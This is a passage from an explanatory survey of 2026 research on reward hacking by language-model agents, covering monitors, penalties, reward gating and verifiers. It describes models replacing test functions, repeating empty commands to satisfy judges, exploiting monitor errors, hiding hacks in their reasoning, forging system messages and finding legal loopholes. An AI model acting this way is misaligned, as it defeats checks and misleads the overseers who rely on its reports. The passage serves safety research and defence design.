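Agents can also do useless parallel work when they get no bonus for it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined coding agents on long programming tasks. In one run, Claude Code was rebuilding a program called tailspin and kept launching subagents to investigate the program's behaviour until time ran out. Some of the subagents never finished, so a finish rate would have detected the problem. In another run, the main agent waited for its subagents' reports before starting to write the program, and was still planning when the run ended.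 The result passed none of 785 tests. A finish rate could have missed this failure, because it would have been 100 percent if every subagent had delivered its report.

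## Checking the action logs of language-model agents: code or a learned judge

The finish term in Kimi K2.5's reward depended only on how many of the orchestrator's subtasks succeeded. A language-model agent's trajectory also includes every command it ran and every message it sent. A short program can check each step for known signs of reward hacking, and a learned judge can look for signs that are hard to describe in code.

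### Penalizing steps that do nothing

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, used both kinds of check to train language models that fix software and carry out tasks on a command line. An agent first writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing a bug and testing a repair, and then carries it out. The reward for each step combines three numbers:

- α is 1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and −1 if it doesn't.
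- β is 1 if the agent achieved the goal of the current stage and −1 if it didn't. Code decides this where it can, and a language model judges the rest.
- γ is −1 if the step breaks one of six written rules and 0 otherwise.

The written rules protect the judge. Some stages call for repeated attempts at a repair, and an agent could give that impression by running the same test several times without changing anything. The rules penalize an agent for:

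- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running a command that does nothing or only waits
- printing fixed text that neither inspects nor changes anything
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step without any action, unless it is the last step
- repeating a command within a stage without having changed anything.

The two rules about repetition are history rules. The program can track consecutive runs of the same command with only the last command and a count that stops at three, but to find repeats anywhere in a stage, it has to keep a list of the commands the agent has already run there. Both rules can penalize sensible behaviour, such as checking several times whether a slow server has started.

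The guard γ can only subtract reward, so a step that breaks no rule earns nothing from it. If γ added 0.1 points for each such step, an agent could earn more by taking harmless, unnecessary steps, much as an orchestrator could earn a bonus for trivial subtasks.

To measure the guard's effect, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps, once with the guard and once without it. They tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved 44.0 percent of them before training, 49.4 percent after training without the guard and 56.0 percent after training with it.

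The model trained without the guard also repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than it had before training, and made 18.7 percent more tool calls than the model trained with the guard, which almost never repeated commands. This is good evidence that the model had learned to satisfy the judge with empty activity, and that simple code largely stopped this behavior.

The judge also made ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues had another language model review 5,912 of the stage rewards, and it found 4.84 percent wrong. The most common error occurred when the record was too long for the judge's input and the judge decided from only part of it. A program that checks one step at a time doesn't have this problem.

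### Blocking access to the answer

A designer can also block a suspicious command instead of penalizing it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's developers did this when training a coding model on problems from public software projects. The solutions were already online, and a copy of a project could include them in its later history, so the developers removed that history.

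Later in training, the agents began retrieving the same information from the internet. The developers couldn't reasonably cut off all access, because the agents needed it to install software and read documentation, so they added a rule to block any tool call containing both a link to a code repository and a network command, and to tell the agent which action it may not take. When they read trajectories afterwards, they found that the improved blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking.

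As in hide-and-seek, the agents turned to a harder exploit after the designers closed an easier one, so a check that works early in training may need changes later. The rule also matches the text of a command regardless of its purpose, so it presumably blocks some harmless downloads.

Both of these systems train one agent at a time, so applying their lessons to teams involves some inference. A designer could run the same checks on every agent's log, but separate counts would miss a command that one agent runs after another agent has already run it. A count for the whole team could penalize two agents that each have a good reason to run the same test. The program would also need to check whether anyone had changed the software between the two runs.

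### How accurate a monitor has to be

When nobody can describe an offence exactly, the designer may need a learned monitor, which will sometimes be wrong. The harm from its mistakes depends partly on how training handles the answers the monitor flags.

Researchers compared two options using Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and a deliberate loophole. The model earned 3 points when its program passed the tests for a problem and another 0.5 for using the right format. The loophole was that the program could replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named the function but did not say that the model could replace it.

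Without any intervention, the model found the loophole after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, 79 percent of its answers to new problems were reward hacks, meaning they passed only the model's own tests. In another 14 percent, the model solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests. Before training, it had hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers.

One intervention was a penalty, which cancelled the 3 points for any hack the monitor caught. The other was screening, which left flagged answers out of the training update so that the model learned nothing from them. The researchers tried these with several monitors and ran each combination three times:

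- A perfect monitor, which compared each answer with the real tests, reduced hacking to about 0 percent with a penalty and 0.9 percent with screening.
- The same monitor with errors added, so that it was right 90 percent of the time, allowed an average of 15 percent hacking with a penalty. One run accounted for most of this.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, prevented hacking in all three runs with a penalty. With screening, one run still ended in hacking.
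- A language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave some protection with a penalty, but two of the three runs with screening ended in hacking.

Screening with a perfect monitor fell slightly short because it removed only full hacks. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to replace tests.

A simple calculation explains why a penalty can fail with a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time. A hack earns 3.5 points if it escapes and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, which gives an average of

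0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earns only 0.5 points for its format, so hacking still earns more on a problem the model can't solve. The researchers suggested subtracting 4 points instead of 3, which would lower the average for hacking to −0.1.

This calculation leaves out honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake. Let d be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, f the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags, and P the penalty for any flagged answer. A hack then averages 3.5 − dP points and an honest wrong answer averages 0.5 − fP, so hacking stops being worthwhile when

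P > 3 / (d − f).

If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and flags 10 percent of honest answers, the penalty has to exceed 3.75 points. At 70 and 30 percent, it has to exceed 7.5 points. A 7.5-point penalty would then reduce the average reward for an honest, correct answer from 3.5 points to 1.25. No penalty can help if the monitor flags honest answers as often as hacks.

The experiment showed a similar loss in learning. The model solved more problems when the monitor was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. The judge caught about 85 to 95 percent of hacks but was right only about half the time overall, and the model learned much less with it than with the probe or the perfect monitor. At the same accuracy, screening did about 2.3 percentage points less harm than penalties, but four screened runs ended with more than 20 percent hacking, compared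 with one penalized run.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a monitor prevents hacking. When used with a penalty, the probe was right only about 80 percent of the time, yet it prevented hacking better than the monitor that was right 90 percent of the time. The probe may have detected activity that came before a hack, which would discourage the model from starting one, but the researchers did not establish this.

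Monitors can also become less accurate during training. In the runs that ended in hacking, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the others it changed little or improved. The drop is consistent with the model learning to exploit the monitor's mistakes, but there were too few runs to be sure. Agents could exploit mistakes in SMALL's yes-or-no answers about plain-English rules in the same way.

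### Why adding rewards can fail

Designers often supplement a reliable check with a softer score, such as a judge's rating or a bonus for short answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can ruin performance on the reliable check even when both rewards measure something useful.

In one experiment, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 1 point for using fewer than 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If careful working takes more than 200 tokens and is right 40 percent of the time, while a guess is right 5 percent of the time, careful working earns 0.4 points on average and guessing earns 1.05. The trained model stopped working through the problems and gave answers about nine tokens long.

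Li and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified setting with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the combined reward treats both alike and gives credit for either one alone, training leads to the behaviour that earns the easier reward, even if the model starts out favouring the harder one.

Giving the softer score less weight doesn't reliably help. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, none is correct and four are short. If brevity earns 0.1 points, the average is 0.05, so the short answers are 0.05 above it and the others 0.05 below. The training algorithm then divides these differences by their standard deviation, which is also 0.05, and gives each short answer +1. A brevity reward of 0.5 would give the same result.

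Li and colleagues' alternative, Trust-Anchored Gating, treats the two rewards differently. With correctness C and brevity B each equal to 0 or 1, it uses the reward

C × (1 + λB) / (1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how much brevity matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The table shows how Qwen3-4B performed on new problems after training with different rewards.

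| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 tokens | 11.8% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 tokens | 20.7% |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 tokens | 20.0% |
| Reward only for both together | 21.9% | 9 tokens | 20.5% |
| Gated brevity | 58.1% | 175 tokens | 33.2% |

If only answers that are both correct and short earn a reward, a long correct answer earns nothing, so the model has no reason to work through a hard problem. The gate still rewards long correct answers and adds a smaller reward for brevity. It reduced the share of problems solved by about 5 percentage points and shortened answers by 44 percent.

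The gate also worked for programs. When the second reward went to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, adding the two rewards together reduced the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved from 59.3 to 10.8 percent. With the gate, it solved 58.5 percent.

A designer who doesn't know which reward is more reliable can train the model briefly on each one alone. Li and colleagues then choose the reward that changes the model's behaviour least, since shortcuts often involve answers the model would almost never have given before. They picked the correctness reward this way in all their tests, but they acknowledge that a reward can change behaviour only slightly and still not match what the designer wants.

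*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also reports a larger benefit from multiplying than from adding. Without a correction to the training signal, Qwen3-4B hacked in 79.0 percent of cases. An additive correction reduced this to 47.9 percent and a multiplicative one to 18.1 percent. The multiplicative correction also raised the share of LeetCode programming problems the model solved from 11.5 to 20.1 percent. These corrections differ from Li and colleagues' gate, so the results support the gate only indirectly.

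Wang and colleagues add their judge's score, β, but limit its size. A step that breaks no written rule earns α + 0.5β in a successful run and α + 0.2β in a failed one, so it earns at least 0.5 in a successful run and at most −0.8 in a failed one. A step that breaks a rule earns at most −1. They use the judge's score and the guard only when at least 75 percent of the attempts at a task succeed, or when none do.

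If every attempt fails, α is the same for all of them, and their rewards differ only through the judge's score and the guard. The small weight of 0.2 then offers little protection, because the training algorithm rescales the differences. In a stage the judge approved, a step that breaks a rule earns −1 and a clean step earns −0.8, while a step in a rejected stage earns −1.2. If the judge rejects most stages, the average falls below −1, so training can still encourage the useless, rule-breaking step.

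The experiment with and without the guard suggests this was not a serious problem in practice. A gate would avoid it by withholding the judge's approval from any stage where the agent broke a rule.

### How a hack spreads between agents

A hack that one agent learned in training can spread to teammates that never received that training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using competition programming problems and a test program that submitted code could manipulate.

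They trained small open models until they used hacks, then chose two as sources. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly changed how the test program reported its results. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly ended the program before the tests could fail. Before solving a new problem, other agents saw a source's successful submissions for different problems.

A written rule flagged a submission only if its code contained a known hack, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter program that those hacks couldn't affect. Hu and colleagues checked 400 flagged submissions by hand and found that all were hacks. The rule doesn't detect every kind of cheating. Some of the trained models wrote the expected answers directly into their code, and such code could pass the stricter program too.

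The table shows how often some of the 14 receiving models submitted a hack of their own.

| Receiving model | 3 examples from Qwen source | 10 examples from Qwen source | 10 examples from Gemma source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

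Most of the smaller open models almost never copied the hacks. Copying a hack takes ability as well as willingness, so a low copying rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer. The hack from the Qwen source probably spread more because it looked like ordinary testing code, whereas the other hack had no apparent connection to the problem.

The low rate for GPT-5.5 also depended on giving it only one attempt. After seeing ten examples from the Qwen source, it used a hack in 24.9 percent of the cases where its first solution failed and it received the error report.

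Hu and colleagues also passed submissions along a chain, so that each agent saw successful work only from the agent before it. To predict whether a rare hack will become more common, they use

R = kθ / u.

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is its chance of submitting a successful hack when exactly one example contains a hack, and u is its chance of passing the tests when no example does. If hacks are rare and make up a share x of the examples, an agent sees one with probability about kx. Each attempt then produces on average about kθx hacks and u ordinary successes, so the share of hacks becomes about kθx/u, or Rx.

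If an agent sees five examples, copies a single hack 10 percent of the time and otherwise passes 40 percent of the time, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25 and the hack spreads. If the agent otherwise passes 80 percent of the time, R is 0.625 and the hack dies out. Hacks are therefore more likely to spread on hard problems, where fewer ordinary solutions dilute them. On such problems, hacks spread along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and comments justifying the hacks became more common and more persuasive.

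Agents can pass on a hack without sharing code. When the Qwen source wrote plans for other agents to implement, and could revise them after a failure, Llama 3.3 70B used a hack on 40.9 percent of problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19.4 percent. When the planner hadn't learned to hack, no model used a hack on more than 1 percent of problems.

A hack can also survive when another agent combines the team's work. When none of the three clean agents had passed the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 23.1 percent of cases with the Qwen source on the team and 42.7 percent with the Gemma source. When at least one clean agent had passed, it almost never submitted one. Some orchestrators also gave a hacking agent more tasks because its record of passing tests looked good, and other agents then saw more of its work.

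### Code review by other agents

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review on the teams with the Qwen planner. In one, self-review, each coding agent had to check whether its solution really solved the problem and rewrite it if not. Without review, the models used hacks on 2.0 to 40.9 percent of problems. Self-review lowered the rate for every model, but most still produced some hacks.

A separate verifier worked better. The agents had up to four attempts to pass the tests before the verifier reviewed their solution, and the verifier could send work back up to four times. All 13 models tested as verifiers reduced the number of hacks in the final submissions, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero. However, even the best verifiers rejected some genuine solutions.

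In a separate test, verifiers could only accept or reject a finished solution, and most accepted more hacks when told the code had passed the automated tests. That result came from the same test program the hacks had manipulated, so the verifiers were not fully independent. Hu and colleagues recommend a final check that doesn't share the training reward's weaknesses.

An imperfect verifier can still stop a hack from spreading. If it accepts a share h of hacks and a share n of other successful submissions, it multiplies R by h/n. In the example where R was 1.25, a verifier that accepts 20 percent of hacks and 90 percent of other submissions reduces R to about 0.28. A verifier that accepts both at the same rate leaves R unchanged, however strict it is.

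Agents' written reasoning is a less reliable guide to their hacks than their code. Hu and colleagues had a language model compare their trained agents' reasoning with the hacks the agents submitted. The Qwen models hid or disguised about 30 percent of their hacks in their reasoning, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did so in nearly every case, although their training had not rewarded concealment. As Hu and colleagues note, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) and Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that models penalized for what they disclose in their reasoning or final outputs can learn to obscure it.

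### Detecting tampering without a judge

Code can also detect misconduct between agents if it has good records. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether language models act as though they care about one another. In one experiment, two agents shared a computer cluster with two graphics processors. One agent had six jobs that would take up almost all the available time, and the other couldn't finish any work unless the first gave up a place in the queue.

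Cassel and colleagues ran this 500 times with five models in each role. They looked for reward hacking in the commands each agent ran, the jobs it submitted and the messages it sent, without a judge. They counted agents that altered their own jobs to depart from the specification, tried to change the other agent's jobs or sent messages disguised as system messages. The agents were not in training and had no stated score to maximize, so the counts measured willingness to tamper rather than a habit the experiment had rewarded.

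The program found 273 attempts to tamper, 222 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini tried in 61 percent of its runs as the agent without a place and 18 percent as the agent with the jobs. No other model exceeded 11 percent in either role.

The cluster's permissions blocked all 153 attempts to change the other agent's jobs. The permissions did not stop agents from changing the code in their own jobs, so some of those changes took effect.

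A written detector covers only the kinds of misconduct its designer thought of. Cassel and colleagues had defined every category in advance except forged system messages, which they noticed while reading the transcripts. They then counted ten such messages, all from Gemini.

They also checked whether the results made sense, to catch tampering they had not foreseen. If the agent without a slot completed a job, the program checked whether the other agent had freed one for it and whether the job had run for a plausible length of time. It also compared the number of completed jobs with a separate record of the cluster, updated about every four seconds. These checks could catch a new exploit without identifying it, as long as the exploit changed the number of completed jobs.

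Cassel and colleagues excluded 46 of the 500 runs from their main results because each had failed a check. This removed 18 of the 100 runs in which Gemini had the jobs, but only 5 or 6 for each of three other models, so the remaining runs are less reliable for comparing how generous the models were.

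## SocioHack: models that search written rules for gaps

Laws have loopholes too, and legislators often amend a law after somebody exploits one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026) reproduces this cycle with language models. It introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings with written rules on matters such as airline tickets, bankruptcy and drug patents. The researchers trained models to score as many points as possible under the rules, without asking them to look for loopholes.

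### How a setting works

Of the 72 settings, 32 come from real regulations with known loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes and kept them as an answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote another 20 settings around planted loopholes, and people checked them. One type of planted loophole involves creating a problem in order to solve it, as the warehouse robots did. The last 20 are the planted cases retold in invented worlds, so a model can't rely on recognizing a real institution.

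The model sees the rules, its role, the scoring scheme and any amendments made so far, then submits a single written plan. The language model Gemini 3 Flash identifies which actions from a hidden list the plan involves, applies a hidden description of their effects and adds up the points.

Training compares six plans at a time. A plan's reward is η + q, where η is 1 if the plan beats the best earlier score, 0.5 if it is valid but doesn't, and 0 if it breaks an amendment or is malformed. For valid plans, q is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects the plan's rank within the group. Plans with η = 0 earn nothing. In this invented example, the best earlier score is 250:

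| Plan | Points | η | q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| C | 120 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| D | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E and F, which break an amendment | any | 0 | – | 0 |

The average is 0.75, so training makes plans like A, B and C more likely. The reward doesn't measure whether a plan serves the purpose of the rules.

A high score doesn't prove that a plan defeats that purpose, since a traveller can also save money by booking early. The researchers therefore checked whether a plan exploited a weakness that one of the hidden amendments was written to close. This test is sensible for the real regulations, because the amendment is independent evidence that somebody considered the conduct a problem.

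There is no such evidence for plans that match no amendment. The trained model produced 29 such plans in the historical settings, and the researchers acknowledge that most of this kind are compliant conduct that happens to score points. The study therefore gives little evidence that the model found new loopholes in real laws.

### How many loopholes the models found

The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Each method could submit 60 plans per setting. The table shows the average percentage of hidden amendments whose loopholes each method found.

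| Method | Historical | Planted | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 independent attempts, no training | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with new amendments | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical settings, where 91 percent of its distinct strategies matched a known loophole. But the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes, and training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional settings, training found fewer loopholes than independent attempts did.

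The model may also have memorized some of the historical loopholes, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. About half of the trained model's historical strategies used loopholes that the model could already name when asked for one directly.

Most discoveries came early. The first strategy found in each historical setting matched 44 percent of the amendments on average, and the first five together matched 57 percent. One strategy can match several amendments because it may combine several tricks, and one airline strategy matched nine out of ten.

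At its best point, a model trained only on the historical settings found over 15 percentage points more of the planted and fictional loopholes than models trained on them directly. This suggests that the model learned general ways of searching rules for gaps. A language model labeled the trained model's strategies in the historical settings, and half of the labels were "threshold evasion", which means getting around a numerical limit.

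Four other open models, trained the same way, found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes. Size made little difference within the Qwen3.5 family, where the 4-billion-parameter model found 51.9 percent and the 9-billion-parameter model 51.6 percent.

### A social-media example

One planted setting rewards social-media articles for engagement, but caps the reward per article and limits submissions. With repeated prompting alone, the model submitted as many articles as it could in the category with the highest reward and avoided moderation penalties.

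The trained model went further. It first found that an article could reach its cap on one measure of engagement alone. It then used the rolling period for counting submissions to raise the total reward available. Both steps followed the wording of the rules, but the rules may not have been meant to encourage articles that do well on only one measure.

In the search for social-media loopholes, repeated prompting scored at most 720 points, while reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as many. The points are simulated, so they don't measure how much a real platform would pay.

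### How little the safeguards helped

The untrained model often refused when the researchers asked it outright for a way to game the rules. It almost never refused when they asked it to maximize points, although many of the resulting plans used the same loopholes. A safeguard that responds to harmful wording would therefore miss such a request.

When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. It was better at recognizing those that raised explicit legal or ethical issues than those that relied on ambiguous procedures.

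Making the penalties in the scoring scheme 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones. The researchers also tried changes to training in three settings where the model had found 70 percent of the loopholes with ordinary training. Making the model's answers less varied worked best, lowering that to 57 percent. If each setting had ten amendments, as the airline one did, that is a drop from 21 loopholes to 17, which could be due to chance.

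### What happened when the rules changed

After each round of training, Gemini wrote a new amendment for every successful exploit, and the model saw these amendments in the next round. Most runs lasted ten rounds, but the researchers continued for 100 rounds in five historical settings.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Amendments added | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
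|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The researchers emphasize that the model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Like the warehouse rule against pushing, many amendments banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. In the drug-patent and credit-card settings, later plans used the same mechanism, adapted to the new wording.

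However, the table suggests that patching made the exploits lower-scoring and harder to get past the rules, even as they changed form. The best scores came in the first half of every run, and by the last round few plans passed, presumably because the rest broke an amendment. A pass rate of zero isn't necessarily a success, though, because dozens of amendments might also block honest plans.

These results are consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost every imperfect reward is hackable, but they don't show that patching is useless.

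### No test of history rules

None of the amendments checked what the model had done earlier. The model submitted one plan at a time, so there was no trajectory to inspect. Its earlier exploits led to new amendments, but Gemini judged each new plan on its own text. The reward depended on the best earlier score, but only to encourage the model to beat it.

The text of some regulations refers to past conduct. For example, a 2003 amendment to US drug law allows only one 30-month delay for each application to sell a generic drug. A reward machine could enforce this with two states, "delay unused" and "delay used". In response to the first loophole that the trained model found in that setting, Gemini wrote essentially the same amendment. But Gemini had to judge from a written plan whether a company would seek a second delay, whereas a reward machine would record each delay as it happened.

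SocioHack can't show whether rules about past conduct are easier or harder to evade than other written rules. One model writes each plan, so it also doesn't test whether separately trained agents would learn to split an offence between them.

### When the judge is also a language model

Gemini simulated the results of each plan, added up the points, wrote the amendments and decided which strategies matched the hidden ones. The researchers fixed the effects of each action in advance because asking a model or a person to judge the consequences directly gave inconsistent rewards. Fixed effects probably make the scores steadier, but Gemini still has to interpret the plan. Training could reward a plan that Gemini misreads, as a coding model can learn to exploit a learned monitor's mistakes.

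To check the matching, the researchers gave 100 pairs of strategies and amendments to people with legal backgrounds, two for each pair. The two people agreed on 83 pairs, which shows that the question is difficult even for them. On those 83, their answers compared with Gemini's as follows:

| | Gemini: match | Gemini: no match |
|---|---|---|
| People: match | 24 | 6 |
| People: no match | 12 | 41 |

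Gemini agreed with the people on 78 percent of these pairs. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* argues that Gemini tends to miss matches, which would make the reported figures too low. But the table shows that Gemini found 36 matches and the people found 30, which suggests the opposite.

In one error, an amendment banned pre-ticked consent boxes, and the strategy removed them. Gemini counted this as exploiting the loophole, although the strategy obeyed the amendment. The researchers reply that such strategies usually appear after an earlier one has exploited the loophole, so they don't add to the number of loopholes found. But they could still raise the share of strategies that appear to match a known loophole.

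False matches matter more when a method produces many strategies, because one match is enough to count an amendment as found. Gemini wrongly accepted 12 of the 53 pairs that people rejected, or 23 percent. If it made independent errors at that rate, an amendment compared with five unrelated strategies would have a 72 percent chance of at least one false match. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence. The sample may not be typical of all pairs, so the error rate can't be used to calculate a corrected total.

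### The boat race in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted Leike and colleagues' gridworlds into text. They kept the original program that calculates both the reward and the hidden score, so they didn't need a language-model judge. Four models, including GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, played without any training on the tasks.

In one task, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of reward but 13.4 on the hidden score. In the boat race, the model ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

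Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming without training, but their prompts didn't tell the models about the reward or the goal. The models also took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't exploiting its absence. The gap arose because the reward left out some penalties. When Çağatan and Zhao told one version of Qwen3-235B to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so part of its failure came from not knowing the task.

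A result that looks safe could also be accidental. In a task testing whether an agent avoids being shut down, the other version of Qwen3-235B scored well because it misidentified the tile that could shut it down as an item to collect.

The training results are clearer evidence of reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all four did badly at first. In the boat race, all four learned to move back and forth over one arrow tile. The two largest earned about 22 points of reward, but their hidden scores stayed near 0. Completing laps gives a hidden score of about 50.

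Çağatan and Zhao then tried several standard remedies on some of the tasks:

- They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes.
- They told the model to explore.
- They showed it its last ten steps instead of two.
- They rewarded more varied output.

None of these corrected the behaviour. A larger reward for variety made the model's output incoherent.

The paper attributes the failures to a lack of exploration, because the models settled on an easy source of reward before finding the intended behaviour. But its results suggest another explanation for the boat race. The version of Qwen3-235B that completed laps earned 24 points of reward, barely more than the 22 earned by moving back and forth for the same number of steps. Even if a model had discovered the full lap, such a small difference in reward would have done little to favour it during training.

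None of the remedies changed the reward. Showing a model more of its past can't make it race if the reward is nearly the same whether or not it races. The history rule suggested earlier for the boat race would change the reward, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test such a rule.
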